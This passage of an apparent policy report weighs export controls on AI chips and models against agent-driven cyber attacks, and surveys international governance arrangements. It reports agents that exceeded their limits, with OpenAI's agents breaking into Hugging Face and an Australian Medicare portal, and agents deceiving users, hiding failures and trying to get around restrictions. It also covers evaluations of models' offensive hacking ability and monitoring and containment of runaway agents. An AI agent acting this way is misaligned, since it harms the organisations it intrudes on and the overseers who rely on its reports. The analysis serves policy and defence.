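If the scaffold lets the agent try each failed subtask once more, and the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, the success rate per subtask rises to 99% and the chance of finishing becomes:

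0.99^20 ≈ 82%

A programmer can add such a retry in a few lines of code, so the licence requirement could depend on whether the exporter reports the rate before or after retries.

Counting tools and agents is easier but is a poorer measure of danger. An office agent connected to 200 business programs could meet the threshold for tool use, while a hacking agent might fall below it with only a command line, which counts as one tool but can run almost any program on a computer. Exporters could also stay just below a limit, as ChinaTalk warns about the parameter test. For example, a company could ship software that allows 59 agents at once, and the buyer could then change the setting to 600.

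The game-theoretic entry is narrower because all its conditions must hold together, but it mostly describes systems other than language-model agents. A language-model agent running at the 50 tokens a second assumed earlier could write only ten tokens in 200 milliseconds, hardly enough to direct ten units. Specialised programs that play fast strategy games can direct that many in that time, and 荣 says that systems from Tencent and NetEase already play at a level above 99% of top professionals. The games would stay outside the controls, but the decision engines behind them, which might also be useful for controlling drones, could need a licence.

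Any fixed number will need frequent revision. The Wassenaar members took four years to amend their text, while METR's time horizons for leading models have been doubling every few months. The Chinese ministry promises to remove technologies from the Catalogue as they become outdated. Doing so would keep the list short, but a technology that is no longer advanced can still be dangerous.

A definition based on purpose would be more precise. A framework built to run break-ins could fall under the amended Wassenaar wording on command and control, and a defence agent could fall under the Chinese ban, because in both cases the maker knows what the product is for. But the GTG-1002 operators combined Claude Code with their own framework. A definition narrow enough to exclude ordinary programming agents would have covered that framework but not Claude Code, which carried out most of the operation.

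## Whether export controls reduce the danger from agents

Even a well-drafted export control is useful only if it makes attacks rarer or less harmful. For that to happen, four premises have to hold:

1. The dangerous ability sits in something a state can withhold.
2. People who are denied it cannot soon get a substitute.
3. Defenders use the delay to strengthen their systems.
4. The cost to allies is smaller than the gain.

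A control that fails on one of these may achieve little even if it succeeds on the others. For example, keeping a model from a rival for a year does not help a hospital that leaves its servers unpatched during that year.

### Where the dangerous ability sits

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that governments focus too much on closed models, when scaffolds, tools and operator skill also matter. The GTG-1002 group fits this argument because it used its own framework with a model that anyone could buy.

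Weaker models are also useful to hackers. In The Straits Times' *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*, the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 says Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled their attacks after they began giving routine work to DeepSeek and other open-weight models. One group used DeepSeek to write attack code, and another used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. TeamT5 could not always identify the model, and attacks may have increased for other reasons. But these groups preferred DeepSeek to stronger Chinese models because it was cheap and rarely refused requests, so a ban on the best American models would not have slowed this part of their work.

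Harder attacks depend much more on the model. On AISI's simulated company network, with the same limit of 100 million tokens, the leading American models got more than twice as far as GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.AI released in June 2026. One Chinese security company, 360, says it matched Mythos by combining AI models with security data and automated tools, but according to Baptista and Chen of Reuters, nobody has independently verified the claim. Unless 360 is right, a state that controls the leading models can withhold useful help with the hardest attacks, though withholding it would make very little difference to routine ones.

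### How far behind the substitutes are

Moonshot's Kimi K3 provides the best-documented test of whether an open-weight model can replace a closed one. UK AISI and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, examined it in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, while the leading US models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable closed models had completed it in six and seven of ten.

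The testers also asked K3 to write working attacks for 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the programs in web pages. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24% on a scale that gives credit for intermediate steps such as making the browser crash. But K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, which lets an attacker take over the target. The leading models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. This is fairly strong evidence of a real gap, because a model that succeeded 10% of the time would fail all 41 tasks only about 1% of the time (0.9^41).

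The gap may be smaller for an attacker than it is in these scores. The testers switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure the models' full capability, but the public versions have those safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. An attacker who cannot get past the American safeguards might therefore achieve more with K3 than with a more capable model that refuses.

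Testers also measure the gap as a lag, in months since closed models reached the same level. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates a lag of four to seven months for recent open-weight models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI (2026) estimated eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but that estimate covered five fields. Its later assessment of GLM-5.2 named the closed models that performed similarly, and their release dates give the lags in the table below. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability to assess Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.3. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, put the same model about four months behind, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests,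 researchers say*.

| Open-weight model | Who measured it | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | CAISI | General | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI | General | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | NIST | Hacking | About 4 months |
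| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Hacking | 6–7 months |

A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks leading models can do doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months behind can do tasks about 55% as long as the leading models can, and a model seven months behind about 36% as long. Developers also use their best models internally before releasing them, so lags based on release dates understate how far other models trail the best existing systems.

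GLM-5.2 was closer on short tasks than on long attacks. Clark (2026) suggests in *Import AI 465* that open-weight models can look strong on tests but generalise less well. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but later results for GLM-5.3 show a similar pattern. According to *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*, a Swedish report by Realtid, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference could easily be due to chance. GLM-5.3 came out about four months after Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from the public because of its hacking ability.

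GLM-5.3 was much further behind on longer operations. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios at least once. In similar but not identical tests, GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed all 12. Still, open-weight models are improving on long operations too. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes K3 as much more reliable over a long attack than earlier open-weight models. K3 was the first open-weight model to finish any of Irregular's scenarios, and GLM-5.3 finished three only two months later.

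Open-weight models are also cheaper to use. AISI estimates that a full 100-million-token attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. If failed attempts go unnoticed, the extra attempts may compensate for using a weaker model, but they do not help with a step that the model cannot do at all.

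### Whether the substitutes are copies

Some American officials say Chinese developers keep up by distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The article suggests that distillation may explain K3's poor results on the hardest hacking tasks. That would make sense if Anthropic's models mostly refused to write attack code, because the copied answers would contain little of it. But a model trained without distillation could also be weak at hacking if its developer had not concentrated on it.

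Z.AI faces a similar suspicion. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security company Graphistry suggest that GLM-5.2 may be an illegal distillation. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.AI says its next model, GLM-5.3, used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and gained its hacking ability from training on longer and more varied tasks. But that does not address the claim about GLM-5.2. Neither Moonshot nor Z.AI has published the full training data that could settle the matter.

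If distillation is the main route, controls on access to the original model look more useful, because nobody can make a copy without first obtaining many of the original's answers. In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, the White House said that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". The blog post *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* disputes this, reporting that GLM-5.1, allegedly distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, beat Opus 4.6 at finding and exploiting real flaws that its authors had already discovered, including one at a major American bank. This was a private test of one model, but it is a counterexample if the allegation is true. A developer can copy a model's general skill and then improve on it with further training.

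Z.AI's account, if accurate, is more of a problem for chip controls. The company says it substantially improved a model's hacking ability within about two months without training a new base model. Further training of an existing model still needs chips, but probably far fewer than training a new base model.

### What defenders do with the delay

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get something similar without safeguards. Anthropic's Project Glasswing does this by letting selected organisations use Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own systems. The four months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 are enough for a browser maker to fix many flaws, but a hospital needs longer to replace a scanner whose software the manufacturer no longer updates.

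Browser makers can also waste some of the time that export controls provide. Firefox's developers work in public, so a fix can appear in the published code before users receive the update. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at about $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. Restricting better models would not remove this danger, but the developers could reduce it by delivering fixes to users sooner after publishing them.

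Some defenders do not need the closed models. In *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI*, Metz describes how the security company Tenzai used Z.AI's open-weight models to win a three-month contest to find weaknesses in the live networks of banks, airlines and government agencies. Experts in the article expect more attacks soon but think defences will improve over time.

There is little public evidence that defenders have used the delay well. AISI and the NCSC urge organisations to prepare, but nobody has shown that hospitals or power companies now patch faster than they did before Mythos. The American order of June 2026 took time away from defenders, because organisations using Mythos 5 for security work lost access to it for at least two weeks.

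### The cost to allies

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to leading models is becoming part of national cyber defence and that a producer state can revoke it within days. In June, companies that used Anthropic's models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same time as its direct customers, because Anthropic was the company that had to comply. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

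Few countries can build a replacement. Woodward and Rogoyski cite figures from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, showing that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for leading AI and produced all 50 of the top-ranked models. The cost of a leading training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and could pass a billion dollars by 2027. Britain has strong researchers and a new national supercomputer, Isambard-AI, which draws about 5 megawatts, but a single leading training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

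The 18-day interruption probably did modest direct harm, but what allies do to avoid another one may do more. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the order with American control of GPS. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000 and kept the power to deny it in a crisis. Europe, though allied with Washington, built its own system, Galileo. RUSI notes that the European Commission has proposed measures for technological independence and that British defence companies are helping to design a national AI model. Other countries are turning to China. Singapore's national AI programme uses Alibaba's Qwen models, and Huawei markets DeepSeek in Africa and Latin America. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American strategy of relying on leading models could be losing ground to these cheaper Chinese models. A shift to them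 would also put more agents beyond any provider's monitoring.

The two main criticisms of controls are in some tension. If open-weight models are good substitutes for controlled models, controls do little to stop attackers, but allies also lose little when Washington cuts them off. If the substitutes are poor, allies lose a lot, but so do attackers who depend on them. Woodward and Rogoyski can answer that attackers have options that law-abiding defenders lack. A criminal can use a stolen key or a false name, while a British hospital has to wait for the licence. This answer is convincing for controls on hosted models, but weaker for controls on chips, because a stolen key can provide access to a model but not the thousands of chips needed to train one.

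### A strategy for dependent states

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that most states rely on several layers of protection rather than train leading models, so that losing a foreign model would reduce a country's abilities without removing them. Governments would negotiate standing guarantees of access, with published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. Important organisations would use at least two suppliers, preferably one from each producer state, keep an open-weight model on computers in their own country, and regularly practise switching to it. States would also pool computing power with their neighbours, train and keep specialists, and continue to spend on ordinary computer security, which for a poor state almost certainly buys more protection per pound today than training a model would.

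Woodward and Rogoyski give these rough costs for the parts that a state can buy:

| Purchase | Cost | Risk it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic computers to run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign government cuts off a model |
| A national model adapted from an open-weight one | Less than $10 million each | Foreign developers neglect local languages and needs |
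| Independent testing and trained staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | The state cannot judge or use the models it obtains |

The open-weight fallback is the most useful part of the plan, but also the most vulnerable. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3. At the $40,000 per chip assumed earlier, one installation would cost about $2.6 million before power and networking. The best chips are also American. Beijing's draft list could restrict future weights too, though the ministry promises automatic licences for open-sourcing.

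The US government might also restrict the fallback. After reports in July that it was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, an association writing for 179 start-up founders and companies asked it to regulate how people use models instead of whether developers may publish them. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued publicly that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. Woodward and Rogoyski report that OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week. All of these companies had commercial interests in the outcome.

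Woodward and Rogoyski advise states to store the weights they obtain, so that nobody can withdraw them. This is sensible, but a stored model quickly falls behind newer ones. If the length of tasks that leading models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, then a year after a state saves its copy, the leading models of the day will handle tasks about six times as long as leading models could when the copy was saved.

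One objection to the strategy is that allies need not prepare because access controls will fail anyway, as American controls on encryption did in the 1990s. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that the controls may fail slowly, and that a state locked out for months would suffer real harm. Others think progress in hacking may level off, which would let older models suffice for longer. Woodward and Rogoyski would welcome that but think it unwise to plan on it. The June order might also prove to be a one-off, but they doubt it because governments tend to reuse powers they have tested. The restrictions on rented computing power that followed in November support their view.

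The plan's guarantee of access is only as reliable as the government that gives it, and Washington is most likely to break it in an emergency, when the ally needs the model most. Money cannot fix this weakness. The plan is still worthwhile because its cheaper parts, such as trained staff and better basic security, also protect against failures unrelated to export controls.

### Harms that export controls do not reach

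Export controls do not address what a producer state's companies do with their own agents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal belonged to OpenAI, so neither licences for foreign customers nor restrictions on chip exports would have covered either case. The containment that Woodward and Rogoyski call for would help more: narrow permissions that an operator can revoke, networks divided into separate parts, and enough monitoring to detect a runaway agent from inside the organisation.

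Developers elsewhere need the same precautions. Irregular told Z.AI's GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so. In a test of finding planted flaws, such code contributed to about 80% of its successful runs. Reuters had identified at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents using Chinese models deceived their users, hid failures or tried to get around restrictions, according to The Straits Times. There was no evidence that any of these agents had escaped its operator's control. Keeping American chips from Z.AI might slow the development of its next model, but it would not make GLM-5.3 follow instructions.

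Export controls also do not restrict domestic criminals or limit how a producer state's armed forces use agents. A chip rule might reduce the number of agents a rival can run, but it would not stop a commander in the producer state from trusting a bad recommendation from a domestic model.

### The case for controls

Supporters of export controls can accept most of this, because controls can reduce the danger without stopping every attack or keeping China behind forever. They only need to delay the most dangerous abilities while defenders fix the vulnerabilities those abilities expose, and limit how many agents a rival can run once it has them.

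Chips are the best candidate for export controls, because Chinese developers have described computing power as a constraint. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In its December 2025 technical report on DeepSeek-V3.2, the company attributed the model's narrower world knowledge partly to using less computation in training. Chinese companies have also gone to considerable trouble to rent chips abroad, and smugglers would not risk bringing in foreign chips if domestic ones were just as good.

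A shortage of chips could limit attacks as well as training. TeamT5 had recorded no attack using Kimi K3 and thought the model was too expensive for hackers to run. That argument is stronger for small groups than for states, however. Sixty-four H100s have a total processing performance (TPP) of about one million, less than a tenth of the November rule's threshold, so an intelligence service could rent enough chips to run K3 without reaching it.

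None of this shows how much of the lag the controls cause. American developers also have more money and customers, and they keep their weights private for commercial reasons. Suppose open-weight models are six months behind but would be four months behind without chip controls. The controls would then account for only two months of the lag. Nobody has measured that difference. The lag has narrowed since 2025, but Chinese developers could still rent advanced chips abroad during that time, so the narrowing does not prove that the controls have failed. The November rule is meant to close that route, and the gap between models trained in 2027 should be a better test.

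On present evidence, chip controls probably delay the strongest Chinese models somewhat, and that delay is valuable where defenders can act within months. The case for the June order is much weaker, because it cut off defenders and allies along with any attackers, and if Anthropic's tests are right, those attackers could have found the same flaws with other models. A narrower control on named foreign intelligence services and suspicious bulk use would keep more of the benefit, though it would still miss an attacker using a stolen key.

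## International arrangements already in place

An export licence cannot help a government once another country's agent has entered its servers. The government then needs a prompt warning, and it may want a say in how foreign developers test their agents. Several international arrangements relate to these needs, but most are voluntary, and the binding ones largely leave out national security.

### Communication between Washington and Beijing

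American and Chinese officials first held talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a new round at their Beijing summit in May 2026, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). China's commerce ministry says that round's first exchange took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports.

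At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments announced a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints their statements together. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promises the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text has "AI Dialogue" and "in November 2026". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry said only that it respects the American wording. The statements otherwise match, and under both the governments will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up the channel. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists this as the seventh item. It also reports that the two militaries want to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon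 as possible. The memorandum could matter as much as the AI channel if an agent ever entered a military network.

Neither statement mentions agents. But according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for Washington, said they could cover uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. On 10 November he said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue.

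It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). By early December, there were no public reports of a separate session between officials. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the two governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange.

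The White House gave no starting date for the incident channel and did not specify which incidents would justify using it, as the Greek technology site InfoCom noted. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements do not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Specialists disagree about what should trigger a notice. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo names an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country as a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that read unpublished files on a Chinese statistics server would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.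 Triolo's lower threshold would produce many trivial notices, but it is better for government systems because a harmless intrusion can look as much like espionage as a harmful one.

Triolo also points out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The Hugging Face breach shows why, because eight days passed between the company cutting off the agents and OpenAI coming forward. If the victim had been a Chinese company, then for most of that time Washington probably could not have told Beijing whose agents they were, however good the channel was.

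Even a government that knows what happened may hesitate to share it. A useful notice would explain how the agent got in, which could reveal both a flaw the recipient might exploit and what the sender's unreleased models can do. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how the two sides protect such information. Former American officials told Chow that the talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably know this, which gives them a reason to disclose little. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

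### Shared knowledge

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI that are open to experts and governments from every region. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who write a yearly summary of research on AI's opportunities and risks. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting at which governments, companies and researchers discuss policy. The Assembly set the first one for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

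Neither body can make rules or demand information from a developer, and the Assembly limited both to non-military uses of AI. The panel can therefore assess the risk that a criminal's agent poses to a hospital, but not the risk from an army's planning agent. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against the appointments.

The International AI Safety Report covers similar topics and is older. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, about 100 experts contribute, and some thirty countries, including China, have nominated people to advise on it. The second edition, published in February 2026, discusses agents directly and warns that people have less opportunity to step in before an agent's mistake does harm. The report makes no policy recommendations, and governments don't have to respond to it. It is also hard for a yearly report to keep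 up with agents. The 2026 edition, for example, appeared five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

State testing bodies have their own network, founded in November 2024 by Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members later dropped "safety" from its name, and it is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In 2025 they jointly tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity weaknesses. The network is probably the most useful of the shared-knowledge bodies for agents, because its staff run the systems themselves and can examine each step. However, members have no duty to report incidents, and China does not belong. If Bessent's exchange of testing methods goes ahead, it would fill part of that gap.

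### Guidance for organisations that use agents

Agents are the main subject of three recent sets of guidance and standards work, none of them binding.

In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence) published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. They advise organisations to introduce agents gradually, begin with low-risk tasks and keep each agent's permissions narrow. The agencies give much the same advice about human employees' accounts. Narrow permissions would have helped the hospital whose administrator's password was in a backup file, because the agent could not have opened the file.

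Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026 for companies that build or use agents. Under the first two of its four parts, companies should limit in advance what an agent can do and which systems it can reach, and name the people responsible for it, including those who must approve important actions. Under the other two, they should test and monitor the agent, and tell users enough to use it responsibly. Companies are legally answerable for what their agents do under Singapore's ordinary law, with or without the framework. The framework is a sensible starting point for a state that depends on foreign models, because permissions are the part of an agent that local organisations control.

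The American effort is at an earlier stage. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to encourage industry standards, open protocols and research into the security and identity of agents. The work on identity may prove the most valuable for national security. If agents carried a verifiable mark showing who runs them, a victim such as Hugging Face could contact the operator within minutes. Spies and criminals would remove the mark, and an agent that logs in with somebody else's password might not present it. The mark would work best for agents whose operators have nothing to hide, which are the ones most likely to cause a misunderstanding by accident.

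### Binding law

The European Union's AI Act imposes the strongest duties of any arrangement described in this section. It applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The repealed American control on model weights and China's draft list both use ten times that threshold. The largest Chinese training runs probably exceed the EU threshold.

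The provider of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". These duties have applied since August 2025. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act does not use the word "agent". However, when the Commission decides whether a model below the computing threshold poses systemic risk, it can consider the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed and Meta has refused to sign, goes further. Signatories have to assess the risks of cyber attack and loss of control, and the code gives deadlines for a first report after the company learns of an incident:

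| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Two exemptions in the Act matter for agents. The first covers AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them. The Act therefore does not apply to a defence ministry's hacking agent, although a company that sells the underlying model to the public still has its duties as a provider. The second covers research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. Tests in real-world conditions are not exempt, but the definition of such tests is built around planned product trials and is an awkward fit for a research agent that unexpectedly gains access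 to someone else's server.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were among the first to sign. Signatories must also ratify the convention to become parties, and it takes effect only after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. Parties must ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, each party may apply the convention's rules or choose other measures that achieve the same aims.

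The convention does not mention agents, and its exemptions are wider than the EU's. It does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect national security, provided those activities comply with international law. Parties agree to exchange information about AI's significant effects on human rights "as appropriate", so each government can decide what to tell the others.

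### Military arrangements

UN talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. The United States, China and Russia all take part. States began discussing the subject there in 2014 and have yet to agree on binding rules, partly because decisions need consensus, so any member can block them. Negotiators had a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement for the convention's review conference in November 2026. Outside those talks, more than 150 states backed a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in late 2025, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

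An agent that ranks targets for an officer to approve is not an autonomous weapon, so the Geneva talks on such weapons do not cover it, though it may influence the decision to attack almost as much as one would.

The REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits cover a broader subject, including decision support. Governments that endorse a summit's document make a political promise, not a legal commitment. Support from the producer states, the United States and China, has fallen. Both endorsed the first document, in The Hague in 2023, but only the United States endorsed the second, in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China did not.

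Trump and Xi may have agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Bessent told CNBC after the Shenzhen meeting that both leaders wanted this, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks contains this. In the Chinese account relayed by Global Times, Xi wanted AI to remain under human control but did not mention military decisions.

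So far, the understanding rests on one official's description. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments would still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. If a hurried officer's approval is enough, neither army would need to change much. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who wants clearly defined limits, told VOA that concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war are still lacking.

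In an earlier, narrower and clearer agreement, Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump, Xi and Russia's President Putin could have repeated this in writing in their joint declaration of 19 November 2026. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), includes a promise of dialogue on nuclear risks but does not mention AI. Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

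### What Washington and Beijing want

The United States rejected global control of AI at the UN in September 2026, as it had a year earlier. According to VOA, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, which he called "almost completely good" but in need of watching. The administration mainly argues that outside rules would endanger the US lead in AI. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

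His position had shifted somewhat by November, when he said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report relayed by Mint. This is consistent with his rejection of global control, because a bilateral channel takes no authority away from the US government, whereas a UN regulator might.

Within the United States, the Trump administration has chosen to rely on promises from companies. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies are to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Although national, the accord matters abroad because three of the signatories have disclosed that their agents broke into other organisations. An auditor who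 checked how those companies isolate their tests could protect foreigners as well as Americans.

Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun described China's talks with Washington as an "important pathway" for AI that benefits everyone, and said the UN should have the central role in a fairer system of governance, according to Yeni Şafak. China set out this position in its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. In July 2025 it also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with Shanghai as a possible headquarters, to help developing countries share in the technology.

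Each government's position serves its own interests. The United States has the stronger companies and would give up the most under common rules. China gains influence in bodies where developing countries hold most of the votes, and its offer to share technology appeals to states that American export controls have shut out. But although China supports the UN, it has not submitted its own export list or its army's AI agents to international review.

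### Who would have had to report the Medicare breach

The June 2026 breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal is a useful test of these arrangements, because an American company's agent entered an ally's system and the Australian government didn't know for months.

| Arrangement | Did it require notice? | To whom, and how fast |
|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | No; announced later, and Australia is not a party | Each other; no deadline published |
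| UN panel and Global Dialogue, International AI Safety Report, institutes' network | No | – |
| Five Eyes guidance, Singapore's framework, US standards initiative | No | – |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably not | EU AI Office; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Council of Europe convention | No | Other parties, "as appropriate"; no deadline |
| Autonomous-weapons talks and REAIM | No; civilian incident | – |
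| White House Accord | No; signed after the breach | No duty to warn victims reported |

Only the EU rules come close to requiring a report. OpenAI sells models in Europe and has signed the code, whose signatories promise to report serious incidents at any point in a model's life, including its development. But the Medicare agent ran on an experimental model that was not on the European market, affected no European system, and did little direct damage, so the AI Office would have struggled to show that OpenAI owed it a report.

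If the code had applied, OpenAI would have had five days to report the breach after learning of it. The company says it learned of the breach in August, so the deadline would have been 5 September at the latest, five days before its email reached a public mailbox in Canberra. But the report would have gone to Brussels, and the Act gives Australia no right to see it.

Officials could have passed on a warning through existing relationships faster than under any of these rules. The Australian and American testing bodies belong to the same network, and the two countries' cyber agencies had published joint advice on agents the month before the breach. If OpenAI had told CAISI in August, an official there could have telephoned a counterpart in Canberra the same day. No American law required such a report, so this would have depended on a habit of reporting to CAISI.

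A telephone call could not have helped in June and July either, because OpenAI did not know then. The work on agent identity might have helped. The portal blocked the agent repeatedly on 18 June, and if each request had carried a verifiable mark of its operator, anyone at Services Australia who looked at the blocked requests could have contacted OpenAI that afternoon.

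## What a binding agreement could limit and how it could be checked

A binding agreement could go further than current arrangements by limiting the training of stronger models, the pace at which AI does AI research, the release of dangerous abilities, and the conduct of agents. Proposals on training are the most detailed, largely because a big training run needs many chips, which inspectors can look for. Rules on conduct would apply most directly to the break-ins of 2026, but they are the least developed.

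### Limits on training

The fullest draft of a binding agreement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. MIRI expects superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if developers build it with present methods. The draft proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations. Runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep computing power equal to more than 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site. These limits are severe enough to prevent anyone from training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24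 operations to train.

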